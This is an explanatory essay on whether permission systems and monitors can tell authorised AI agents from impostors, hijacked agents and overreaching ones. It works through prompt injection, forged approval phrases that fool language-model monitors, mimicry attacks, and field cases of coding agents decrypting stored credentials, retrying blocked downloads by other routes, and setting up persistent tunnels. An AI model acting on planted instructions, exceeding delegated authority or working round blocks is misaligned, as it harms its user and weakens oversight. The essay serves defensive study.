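# Whether runtime permission systems can tell authorised from unauthorised software agents

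## What a permission system sees when a program asks to act

A permission system, also called access control, is software that allows or refuses each action a program requests while it runs, such as opening a file, sending a message or moving money. Phones, laptops and banks all have one, usually several in layers, and people rarely notice them because the rules allow most requests. The monitor is the component that receives each request and returns "allow" or "refuse". A principal is a person, organisation or program that holds authority in the system and is responsible for how that authority is used.

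Many requests come from agents, which are programs that choose and take actions on a principal's behalf. An AI agent is driven by a language model; a typical example is an assistant that reads someone's mail and pays their bills. An agent is authorised to take a particular action when the relevant principals have permitted it to do so. An unauthorised program can make exactly the same request as an authorised agent. Whether a permission system can tell the two apart depends first on what information reaches the monitor, which is less than one might expect.

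### The matrix and the monitor

The basic model dates from the early 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and needed protection from each other's mistakes and malice. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, drew it as a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, Lampson's deliberately neutral word for a context in which a program runs and which carries certain powers. Each column belongs to an object, which can be anything that needs protection: a file, a terminal, another program. The cell where row d meets column x holds a set of access attributes such as "read" or "write". Call that set A(d, x). When a program in domain d requests operation r on object x, the rule is:

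*allow the request if r is in A(d, x), and refuse it otherwise.*

In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns a file, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 the right to read it. If domain 3 tries to write, the program that handles files looks up the cell, finds no "write" there and refuses. Owners can add attributes for other domains, and a "copy flag" on an attribute lets its holder pass it on, so the table changes as people share things. But a cell holds only kinds of access, so a domain with "read" can read the file for any purpose.

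The lookup also needs the right d. Lampson illustrated this with an idealised system of programs that share nothing and communicate only by sending messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender can write anything in the last three places, but the system adds the first number and the sender can't alter it, so the recipient can trust that number as far as it trusts the system.

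A year later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the component that does the checking, called the reference monitor. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so the design had to account for malicious users who were authorised to log in. The reference monitor compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of authorised kinds of reference. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

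Commercial systems of the day did badly against that list. The Honeywell 635, running the GCOS III operating system, confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

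Even a perfect reference monitor must rely on something else to identify users, because Anderson's concept presupposes "positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times" and includes no method for achieving it.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, for example by checking a password. A system authorises a principal when it grants them access to something, for example through an entry in the access matrix.

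Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A thief who types a stolen password defeats authentication even if every entry in the access matrix is correct. A careless entry in the matrix can open a salary file to a colleague whose identity the system has correctly verified. Things can also go wrong when neither fails. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

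Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles matter most here. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers therefore need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and should be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege among the staples of security practice and complete mediation among the ideas that "failed to thrive".

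Neither complete mediation nor least privilege adds information about where a request came from, beyond the identity that complete mediation requires. Least privilege reduces the set of requests that can succeed, but it doesn't separate good requests from bad ones within that set. For example, an assistant whose job is paying bills needs permission to pay them, whether a particular payment request is good or bad.

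### Why programs carry their user's permissions

On an ordinary desktop or server, the d in the lookup is a user account. When someone logs in, the operating system checks the password and labels the session with that person's account. Every program the person starts gets the same label, and so does every program those programs start. When one of them tries to open a file, the monitor compares the label with the file's permissions. Lampson mentions that CTSS, one of the first systems with any protection, already decided access by the name the user had given at login.

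There are decent reasons for this arrangement. A word processor has to open any document its user can open, and few people would write a separate list of files for every program they own. The arrangement also settles who is accountable. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the user as the individual who assumes accountability for what a running program does, and the label on the program ties its actions to that user.

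The drawback is that a program receives powers it does not need. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the danger with a "borrowed" program, one that somebody else wrote. If it runs in the borrower's domain, it can use everything the borrower can use. Suppose two programs run on one laptop under the same account: an assistant that the owner installed to help with her taxes, and a malicious program that came with a free font. Each requests the file of last year's tax return. The monitor receives the same account, operation and file from both, so the same cell of the matrix applies to both requests.

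The matrix doesn't force this outcome. Anderson's definition allows rules based on a program's function as well as on its user, and Saltzer and Schroeder's remedy was to run the borrowed program in its own domain. Phone operating systems do something similar by keeping each app in a separate compartment. Giving the assistant its own row in the matrix would separate it from the unwanted program that came with the font. It would not show why the assistant made the request, which matters a good deal for AI agents.

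### How an AI agent works

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program wrapped around it. The wrapper assembles a long text, the context, from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, which are operations such as "search mail" or "make payment". The model takes in the context and produces more text. If that text has the form of a tool call, the wrapper carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model itself never touches a file or a bank account; it writes requests, and the wrapper sends them with whatever credentials it holds. (A credential is data that a program presents to show who it is or what it may do.)

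The model therefore receives everything it works from in one stream, including the user's instruction and the body of every email the agent has opened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with conventional distributed systems, which keep the logic that controls the program separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent's context mixes the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this mixing by planting text in data that the agent will read, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no password or flaw in the operating system, and may need only to send an email.

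### One payment, four origins

Suppose Ruth runs a bakery and has an AI assistant on her laptop. She has connected it to the bakery's bank account and allowed it to make payments, which is an act of delegation: she has passed part of her own authority to an agent. One morning the bank receives a request to pay an invoice from Dunmore, the firm that services her ovens. It contains these fields:

- the account to debit, which is the bakery's
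- the payee's name and account number, which are Dunmore's
- the amount, £1,840
- the payment reference, "Invoice 2217"
- the date for the payment, today
- a client identifier, the name under which the assistant is on file at the bank
- an access token, a string that the bank issued when Ruth connected the assistant, and a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds it.

The bank's server adds the time of arrival and the laptop's network address. Real payment interfaces differ in the details, and many banks would also ask Ruth to confirm on her phone. This bank does not, so the request itself is the only evidence it has.

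At least four situations could have produced that request. The assistant may be an authorised agent. The sender may be an impostor, another program presenting the assistant's credentials. The assistant may also be a hijacked agent, the genuine program steered by someone who has no authority over it, or an overreaching agent, which goes beyond what its principal permitted without an attacker's involvement.

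| Origin | What differs in the world | Does any field record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent | Ruth checked the invoice and told the assistant to pay it. | No. Her instruction stays in the assistant's context. |
| Impostor | Another program on the laptop copied the token and sent the request. Ruth had decided nothing. | No. The client identifier and token are the assistant's, and the network address is the same. |
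| Hijacked agent | Ruth asked for a summary of her mail. Hidden text in a message from Dunmore instructed the assistant to pay at once. | No. The bank never receives the message or the rest of the context. |
| Overreaching agent | Ruth asked for a list of unpaid invoices so that she could decide. The assistant drew up the list and then paid one. | No. The token covers payments in general, and no field holds the limit she set that morning. |

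The payee is deliberately Dunmore in every case. Thieves generally want the money in their own account, and a bank can treat an unfamiliar payee as a clue. But a firm that bills for repairs it never made collects through its usual account, and no thief is behind the overreaching assistant.

Authentication broke down in only one of these cases, when the bank took the impostor for the assistant. The hijacked assistant and the overreaching one were exactly the program that the bank took them for. The authorisation record was accurate too, as far as it went, since Ruth really had allowed the assistant to make payments. She just hadn't asked for this one. (The hijacked assistant is an instance of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for a party who lacks that authority.)

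Adding a field such as "approved by the customer: yes" would not show that the customer had approved the request, because the sender would fill it in. An impostor can write "yes" as easily as the assistant can, and a hijacked assistant may well write it if the planted text includes a claim that Ruth has approved the invoice. The new field would be like the 31, 45 and 9 in Lampson's message. For it to be as reliable as the 6389, something other than the sender has to supply or verify it.

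### Why a list of expected actions fits an AI agent badly

None of these origins requires AI. A thief can steal a payroll script's credentials, and a bug can make the script pay people twice. But ordinary programs have a workable defence, because their programmers decided in advance which calls they can make and in what order. A conventional bill-paying program reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and submits the payment. An administrator can list those calls and have the monitor refuse all others. If the program tries to open the tax folder, something has clearly gone wrong.

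Such a list often can't be written for an AI agent, because the model chooses its actions at run time and, as Zhou and Zhang note, the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Ruth's assistant, asked to pay the Dunmore invoice, may find that the attachment won't open, search last year's mail for another copy, notice that the account number has changed, and write to Dunmore to ask why. These steps are all sensible, but hardly anybody would have listed them beforehand. A list that omits them stops the assistant whenever something unexpected turns up, while a list that covers them lets it read old mail and write to outsiders, which is all a hijacked assistant needs to leak the mail.

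Two routes to the same result can also need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. Sending the records discloses them to another party, and permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. Someone may also withdraw approval for a message while it waits in a queue. A good result does not show that every action was authorised, since an agent can exceed the user's authority and still complete its task.

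## Why identical requests must receive identical answers

When a request arrives, a monitor bases its answer on the information it consults, which may include the request's fields, the access matrix, the clock and a log of earlier requests. All of this information is the monitor's input, x. A monitor that follows fixed rules is a function m, and m(x) is either "allow" or "refuse". Two situations that produce the same x therefore get the same answer, however sophisticated the rules are.

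Some monitors involve chance, for example because they consult a language model whose output varies between runs. For these, let g(x) be the probability of "allow". Two situations with the same x then have the same probability of being allowed, although the individual answers may differ. If Ruth's bank refused half of all payments at random, it would stop her payments as often as an impostor's.

The bank's log is part of its input, so two requests that match field for field can receive different answers. If the assistant submits the Dunmore payment twice, the bank may pay the first time and refuse the second as a duplicate, because the log then contains the first payment. The log can't distinguish the four origins of Ruth's payment, because in each of them the bank is receiving the request for the first time, with the same log.

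### What a monitor can enforce by watching actions

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps a program takes as it runs and can stop the program before the next step. Reference monitors, firewalls and most other operating-system protections work this way. A tool that analyses the program's code in advance does not, because the code also shows what the program would do in other circumstances.

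Call one complete sequence of steps a run. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets these conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- A run that has broken the policy stays in breach, whatever the program does next. The monitor can't let a bad step through in the hope that a later one will make up for it, because the program might stop in between.
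- Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, meaning roughly that nothing bad ever happens during a run. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it refuses every attempt to send.

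Access control is a safety property, because each breach is a forbidden operation at the end of a finite sequence. A guarantee of service is not a safety property. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, no monitor can enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" by stopping a program, because time passes even when the program is stopped.

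Rules about leaking information fail the condition that a policy must be evaluated on each run by itself. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, applied this to AI agents using the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but must not let the reasons for her busy slots influence what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself, and the leak is the difference between them. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't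 catch it.

Pandey and colleagues gave the steps of such runs, one at a time, to nine language models acting as monitors. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in 3, compared with 1 in a harmless control. When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and one, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it 17 times. The leaking runs came from a solver that searched for them. An actual agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not leak in 80 episodes of a similar task. The experiment tested what monitors can detect, so it doesn't show that assistants often leak in this way.

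Schneider's theory also depends on what counts as a step. In his version of the access matrix, each step has the form "principal p invoked an operation on object o that requires right r". The identity p is part of the step, so this monitor, like Anderson's, relies on something else to supply it correctly. Similarly, "pay only invoices that Ruth has approved" is a safety property if her approvals are among the steps. The bank's input contains no approvals, so no monitor at the bank can enforce this rule.

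### Why undetectable viruses are a different problem

A well-known impossibility result in computer security sounds similar. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) called a program a virus if it can infect others, which means inserting a copy of itself, sometimes in changed form, into their code. He proved that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus.

Suppose somebody had such a detector, D. A programmer could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. D would be wrong either way, because if it returns "virus", the program infects nothing and so isn't a virus, and if it returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs.

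The detector in this proof has all the information it needs, because it has the program's entire code, but no procedure can derive the right answer from that code every time. With Ruth's payment, the input doesn't contain the difference between an authorised agent and an unauthorised one. The computation would be trivial if it did, but even unlimited computing power can't supply the missing information.

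The two limits also differ in whether a cleverer rule can help. Cohen's proof allows for detectors that catch many viruses and make some mistakes, and he pointed out that for any particular virus, some scheme can catch it, for example by looking for a marker in its first line. A cleverer detector can therefore do better with the same input, whereas a cleverer rule cannot tell identical requests apart.

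Cohen came closer to Ruth's problem when he considered detecting viruses by their behaviour. A virus requests the same operating system services as other programs, and those services are "legitimate in legitimate uses".

### How differently a monitor can treat real and forged records

Real and fake requests often differ slightly in wording or layout, and a monitor can use those differences to tell them apart. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) proved how much a monitor can gain from this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. They studied AI agents whose permissions come from software that reads the user's request and writes down what the agent may do. If the text includes a record such as an invoice, the software may permit a payment to the account on that invoice. The software has to decide from the text alone, with no information about who wrote which part.

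Let L(x) be the probability that the input is x when the record is legitimate, and F(x) the probability when an attacker forged it. The total variation distance D between L and F measures how far apart they are. To calculate it, take every input that is more probable for a legitimate record than for a forged one, and add up the differences:

*D = the sum of L(x) − F(x) over every x for which L(x) is greater than F(x).*

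D is 0 if legitimate and forged records produce the same inputs equally often, and 1 if no input can arise in both ways. Fei and colleagues' theorem is:

*share of legitimate records admitted − share of forged records admitted ≤ D.*

The monitor admits input x with probability g(x), whoever wrote the record, because its only input is x. Each x therefore contributes g(x) × (L(x) − F(x)) to the gap between the two shares. The gap is largest when g(x) is 1 wherever L(x) is greater than F(x) and 0 everywhere else, because every positive difference then counts in full and no negative difference counts. This maximum is D, so some monitor reaches the bound, although whoever builds it has to know both L and F.

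Suppose, for example, that invoices come in three formats and that nothing else in the input helps to tell real ones from forgeries.

| Format | Legitimate records | Forged records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF with letterhead | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Plain PDF | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Text in an email | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Only the letterhead format is more common among legitimate records, so D is 0.2. A monitor that admits 95% of legitimate records must admit at least 75% of forged ones.

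In fact it will admit more than that. The best strategy, by a standard statistical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is to admit first the format with the highest ratio of L(x) to F(x), then the next highest, and so on until enough legitimate records get through. With these frequencies, it gives:

| What the monitor admits | Legitimate records admitted | Forged records admitted |
|---|---|---|
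| Letterhead only | 70% | 50% |
| Letterhead and plain PDFs | 90% | 80% |
| All PDFs and half the emails | 95% | 90% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

The monitor reaches the full gap of 20 percentage points only if it rejects 30% of legitimate records. If it has to accept 95% of legitimate records, even the best possible monitor also accepts nine in ten forgeries.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind raises D slowly, if at all. If a sender's records are independent of one another, judging two together raises D from 0.2 to 0.24, but if D is 0 for one record, it stays 0 however many are judged together.

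The example also overstates how well the monitor performs, because it treats the attacker's habits as fixed. An attacker who learns that letterheads work better can use more of them, much as intruders in mimicry attacks imitate a program's normal behaviour. If forged records match real ones in format and in the values they contain, and nothing else in the input depends on who wrote them, D falls to 0 and the monitor admits forged records at the same rate as legitimate ones. Planted instructions are easier to spot, since ordinary invoices don't contain instructions for an AI model. In Fei and colleagues' experiments with conversation summaries, the strongest models marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted account details.

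### One field that the attacker cannot forge

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message. Suppose Dunmore and the other suppliers share keys with the monitor and tag every invoice they send. The three formats are as common as before, but now every legitimate record has a valid tag and no forged one does. No input can be both a legitimate record and a forged one, so D is 1. A monitor that checks only the tag admits all the legitimate records and none of the forged ones.

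If one in ten legitimate records lacks a tag, regardless of format, the same rule admits 90% of legitimate records and still no forgeries. To get back to 95%, the monitor has to admit some untagged records, and even the best way of choosing them lets through about 36% of the forgeries.

A field that the sender fills in, such as "approved by the customer: yes", does much less, and attackers can exploit it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, took text that language models were checking for policy violations and added a short phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval. For 8 of 11 models, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study that ran monitors on recorded agent sessions, notes that policies that use more context can discriminate better but then depend on content that an attacker can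 write.

A field that can't be forged still doesn't help a monitor if it is the same in authorised and unauthorised cases. Fei and colleagues built a system that attaches a MAC to each of the user's messages on arrival and lets only tagged text determine the agent's permissions. If Ruth types Dunmore's account number herself, a forged notice with another number can't change the permission. But if she writes "pay the account on the invoice", her message and its tag are the same whether the invoice is real or forged, so the original bound applies again to a monitor that goes on to read the invoice. The monitor needs evidence of who sent the invoice to tell a real one from a forgery.

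### Identical in the record, identical in effect

Two requests can match in everything the monitor receives and still have different consequences. On the laptop described earlier, the tax assistant and the malicious program from the font both ask to read last year's tax return, under the same account. The operating system returns the same bytes to each. The assistant fills in a form with them, and the other program sends them to a stranger. A monitor that also received the program's name, or where the data went next, would have had a basis for telling the two requests apart.

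It's less obvious what a permission system should detect if the effects are identical as well. Suppose the overreaching assistant pays an invoice that Ruth owes, on the day she would have paid it anyway. Dunmore has its £1,840, and the bakery's accounts look the same as if she had paid it herself. Arguably, there's nothing left to protect. Refusing the payment would have taken up some of Ruth's time, perhaps led to a late fee, and gained her nothing.

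The remaining point is that Ruth had kept the decision for herself. Cohen's paper contains an example, a virus that spreads through a computer and compresses other programs to save space. It asks the user's permission each time, so Cohen does not count it as a Trojan horse, a program that hides a harmful function behind a useful one. If the virus did not ask, the same files would end up compressed on the computer of an owner who would always have agreed, but that owner would have lost the chance to say no.

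Accountability also differs. The bank's records attribute the payment to Ruth, and she has to answer for it to her accountant or a business partner, even though she didn't decide to make it. People who judge actions only by their results will give these differences little weight when the results are the same, and a permission system can't determine whether they are right.

Consent still matters for a practical reason. The monitor has to decide before a request takes effect, and it can't give a harmless request a better chance of approval than a harmful one that looks the same. If the bank allows the overreaching payment because Ruth owed the money, it must be just as likely to allow the hijacked assistant's payment for a repair that Dunmore never made.

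A bank with no better input can still limit the damage. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes two ways to stay safe when observations can't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one. Designers can rule out the unsafe situation when designing the system, or they can allow only actions that are safe in both. The bank could accept the assistant's requests only as drafts for Ruth to release, because saving a draft moves no money, whoever asked for it.

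### Choosing what the monitor receives

Ray proved that for any fixed set of inputs there is a best possible trade-off between blocking legitimate actions and missing bad ones, and that no combination of rules using only those inputs can improve on it. Adding inputs never makes the best trade-off worse, but it doesn't always make it better.

Ray also tested what happens when the missing information is added. He took 123 actions from a set of test tasks for AI agents and made two versions of each. The action and the text of the instruction behind it were identical, byte for byte, but one version gave the user as the instruction's source and the other gave the output of a tool, which an attacker might control. Each language model then scored how suspicious the two versions were. A model that receives only the action can do no better than chance, or 0.5. With the source included, a model with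 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) ranked the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 0.967 of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.561, and one with half a billion scored 0.500. The extra input was necessary, but the two smaller models made little or no use of it. The experiment also supplied the source as a fact, whereas a real system would have to establish it.

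Pandey and colleagues compared a series of monitors, each given more information than the last. They distinguished eight kinds of violation, including departures from the user's task, disclosures beyond what someone had consented to, and the use of delegated authority without a fresh check. A monitor given neither the user's intent nor any other context detected none of them. As they added records of the user's intent, of where data came from, of consent and of delegation, the number detected rose to seven. The remaining violation, the calendar leak, requires a second run for comparison. The exact counts depend on how they divided up the violations, and each improvement assumes that the added records are accurate. The value of any added input therefore depends on who could have written it and which of the four origins of Ruth's payment it would distinguish.

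## Telling agents apart by how they behave

A monitor can gather more information by recording what a program does over time. Ruth's bank sees only a payment, but a monitor on her laptop could also record which messages the assistant opened beforehand, which files it read and which sites it contacted. Behavioural detection means judging a program or a user by such a sequence of actions.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguished two ways of detecting intrusions from behaviour. Signature detection raises an alarm when a sequence of events matches a description of known bad behaviour, so it tends to miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when behaviour departs from a profile of what is normal for a particular user or program. It can catch new attacks, but a patient intruder may gradually shift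 the profile until his behaviour counts as normal.

Both work only when the difference shows up in the sequence, and sometimes it doesn't. If Ruth tells the assistant to pay whatever she owes Dunmore, it opens the morning's mail, reads the invoice and pays it. If she asks only for a summary, a hijacked assistant can take exactly the same steps. The total variation bound applies to whole sequences as well as single records, so even a complete log of these steps can't distinguish the two cases.

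### Fifty users and their commands

Early researchers studied human impostors, called masqueraders, who use somebody else's account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of the Unix operating system for *Computer Intrusion* (2001). For privacy reasons, they kept only the command names and left out details such as file names.

They chose 50 people as targets and used the other 20 as intruders, inserting stretches of the intruders' commands into the targets' records. They left each target's first 5,000 commands unaltered so that a detector could learn the person's habits. The detector then had to classify the next 10,000 in blocks of 100, and the investigators didn't know which blocks came from intruders.

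The simplest of the six methods gave a block a high score if it contained commands that the user had never used before, especially ones that few other people used. Such commands are informative because people's habits differ a lot. Almost half of the command names in the training data were each used by only one person.

| What the method examined | Intruders' blocks caught | User's own blocks flagged |
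|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar and rare commands | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| How well the user's habits predict the next command | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Longer chains of commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Matches with the user's past ten-command sequences | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| How well the block compresses alongside the user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Whether transitions between commands fit the user's history | 69.3% | 6.7% |

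Four of these methods had a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and all four exceeded it. Schonlau and colleagues had deliberately made the task hard by using ordinary users doing ordinary work as the intruders, whereas a real thief would probably do something stranger. They concluded that none of their own methods could sensibly be the only defence. A later study, *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach*, profiled how people search a computer and caught every test masquerader with 1.4% false alarms, though on the researchers' own data.

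AI agents also behave in distinctive ways. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier on records of what AI agents did in a web browser. The classifier identified the language model behind an agent about ten times as often as random guessing would, but did less well at detecting models that were not in its training data. *FP-Agent* (2026) separated seven browsing agents from human users, and from one another, by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

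Such a fingerprint could expose an impostor that runs on a different model from the assistant it claims to be. It is less useful against an impostor that runs the same software, and it may raise a false alarm when the assistant's developer switches to a new model. A hijacked or overreaching assistant is still the genuine program, so a check that identified it correctly would let it through.

### Imitating a normal profile

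The intruders in the Unix experiment did not try to blend in. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) considers an attacker who knows how the detector works and adapts to it. The test case was a detector called pH, which monitored a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). During training, pH learned which short sequences of calls occur when the program runs normally. Afterwards, it raised alarms and slowed the program down when unfamiliar sequences appeared.

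An attacker can often work out roughly what such a profile contains, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. After taking control of the program, the attacker looks for a way to do the damage using only call sequences found in the profile, adding calls that have no effect where needed. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack. They altered some steps of an existing attack that pH detected and found a version that matched the learned profile completely. They also noticed that nearly all detectors of this type ignored the details of each call, such as which file a program was opening, so a harmless step and a harmful one could look alike.

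Wagner and Soto studied one attack on one program, with one detector. They checked the altered sequence against the profile but never ran it on a live machine, and they wrote that it was unclear how serious the threat was in practice. Their result shows that a normal-looking sequence can be an attack, but not how often attackers could produce one.

They advised designers to keep profiles as narrow and precise as possible. That is difficult with an AI agent, for the same reason that its actions are hard to list in advance. Prompt injection may also spare an attacker the need to imitate the agent, since the genuine agent carries out the attacker's steps in its usual way.

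### Coding agents and rules written for intruders

Programs can also behave alike when nobody intends to deceive. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways of finding AI agents that employees run without their IT department's approval. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do software installers and administrators' scripts. To isolate this problem, they built "behavioural twins", copies of an agent program that talked to a service with no AI behind it.

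Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis' own detector, which also identified the service at the other end of each connection, flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 artificial agents in most runs. They tested on a single workstation, which is too small a trial to rank detectors. Finding an agent also doesn't show whether the organisation has approved it, because approval depends on the organisation's policy, not on what the agent does.

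Field data show that security software can also confuse working agents with intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of June 2026 on Windows computers that run the company's security software. It examines cases in which Sophos' rules blocked an attempted action by a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs software for a developer) or by a program the agent had started. Credential access, meaning attempts to get at stored passwords and similar secrets, made up 56.2% of these blocking hits. Execution, meaning running code in ways typical of intruders, made up 28.8%. Sophos counted affected machines, so one agent repeating an action could not dominate the figures.

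One rule, which stops programs from decrypting login data saved by a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, triggered it by decrypting browser data while automating a browser session. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but still thought the rule should have fired. In another case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was running with its permission prompts switched off when it closed the user's browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials.

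When OpenAI's agent Codex tried to install the programming language Python from its official website, Sophos' software blocked the utility it used for the download. The agent tried several variations and, about ten minutes later, switched to a different utility, which the software also blocked. Both utilities come with Windows, and intruders often use them. Analysts used to treat this kind of switching as a sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

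Sophos has narrowed one of these rules, which is more than five years old and detects a way of formatting commands that intruders used as a mild disguise, because coding agents format some commands similarly. It would leave other rules in force, because decrypting browser credentials, listing saved passwords or adding a program that starts with the computer is risky whoever does it. An agent that has decrypted its user's passwords can leak them by accident or because of a later prompt injection.

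The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos data, described how a security team might narrow a rule by exempting an agent's own processes, its working folder or downloads from reputable sites. This reduces false alarms, but a hijacked agent runs as the same process and often in the same folder, so the exemption applies to it too.

The Sophos percentages describe how the blocked activity was distributed, not how often agents trigger a block, which can't be calculated because Sophos published no totals. The sample covers one week and only Sophos customers, and Sophos sells the kind of protection it was assessing. Sophos also gave no count of real attacks, so nobody can calculate the share of false alarms from these data. Such a count would be hard to produce because, as Sophos acknowledged in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), an attacker's use of AI often leaves no visible trace in the company's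 records. Sophos called the June analysis a first pass.

### One laptop, two readings

A case from Elastic, another security company, shows how far detailed records can take an investigator. On 23 July 2026, alerts led its analysts to a developer's Mac on which Claude Code was running with fewer approval prompts than usual. The analysts reconstructed the session from the laptop's logs:

- A script started by the agent waited for a web address to respond, logged in with a username and password, and fetched figures on spending.
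- The address belonged to a free tunnelling service, which makes a program on someone's computer reachable from the internet.
- The session opened another tunnel, through a different provider, to a program on the laptop itself.
- It installed background jobs to keep the tunnels running after a restart and to check every minute that the public link still worked.

This could easily be an intrusion. Criminals use free tunnels, malware often keeps contacting a server until it gets an answer, and attackers commonly use background jobs that survive a restart to keep control of a compromised machine. Security software had also been flagging tunnelling and private-network programs on the same laptop for three days. But the web addresses and the data requested also fit a developer who had built a small business dashboard and asked Claude Code to set up remote access to it.

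Elastic left both readings open. The records had gaps, including the exact command that started one of the tunnels, but filling them would probably not have shown whether the laptop's owner had wanted this activity. Asking the owner would presumably have settled that quickly.

Elastic therefore advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity even when a trusted coding agent is involved, to reconstruct the whole session instead of judging single events, and to record both explanations when the evidence supports both. This is reasonable advice for an investigator who has time, but a permission system has to allow or refuse the tunnel when the program tries to open it, even if the evidence supports both explanations.

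### Ten malicious actions in a million

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if malicious actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and about 10 true ones.

It catches 9.9 of the 10 malicious actions on average. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

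*9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.*

People tend to expect something close to 99%, because they overlook how rare the malicious actions were to begin with. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. Catching all 10 malicious actions would hardly change the result, since the false alarms outnumber them so heavily. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference:

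| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 records, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of people who supervise industrial plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

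Intruders produced 4.74% of the data in the Unix experiment, and at that rate more than half of the alarms from the method based on unfamiliar commands were real. If intruders had produced only one block in 10,000, the same method would have given about 350 false alarms for each real one.

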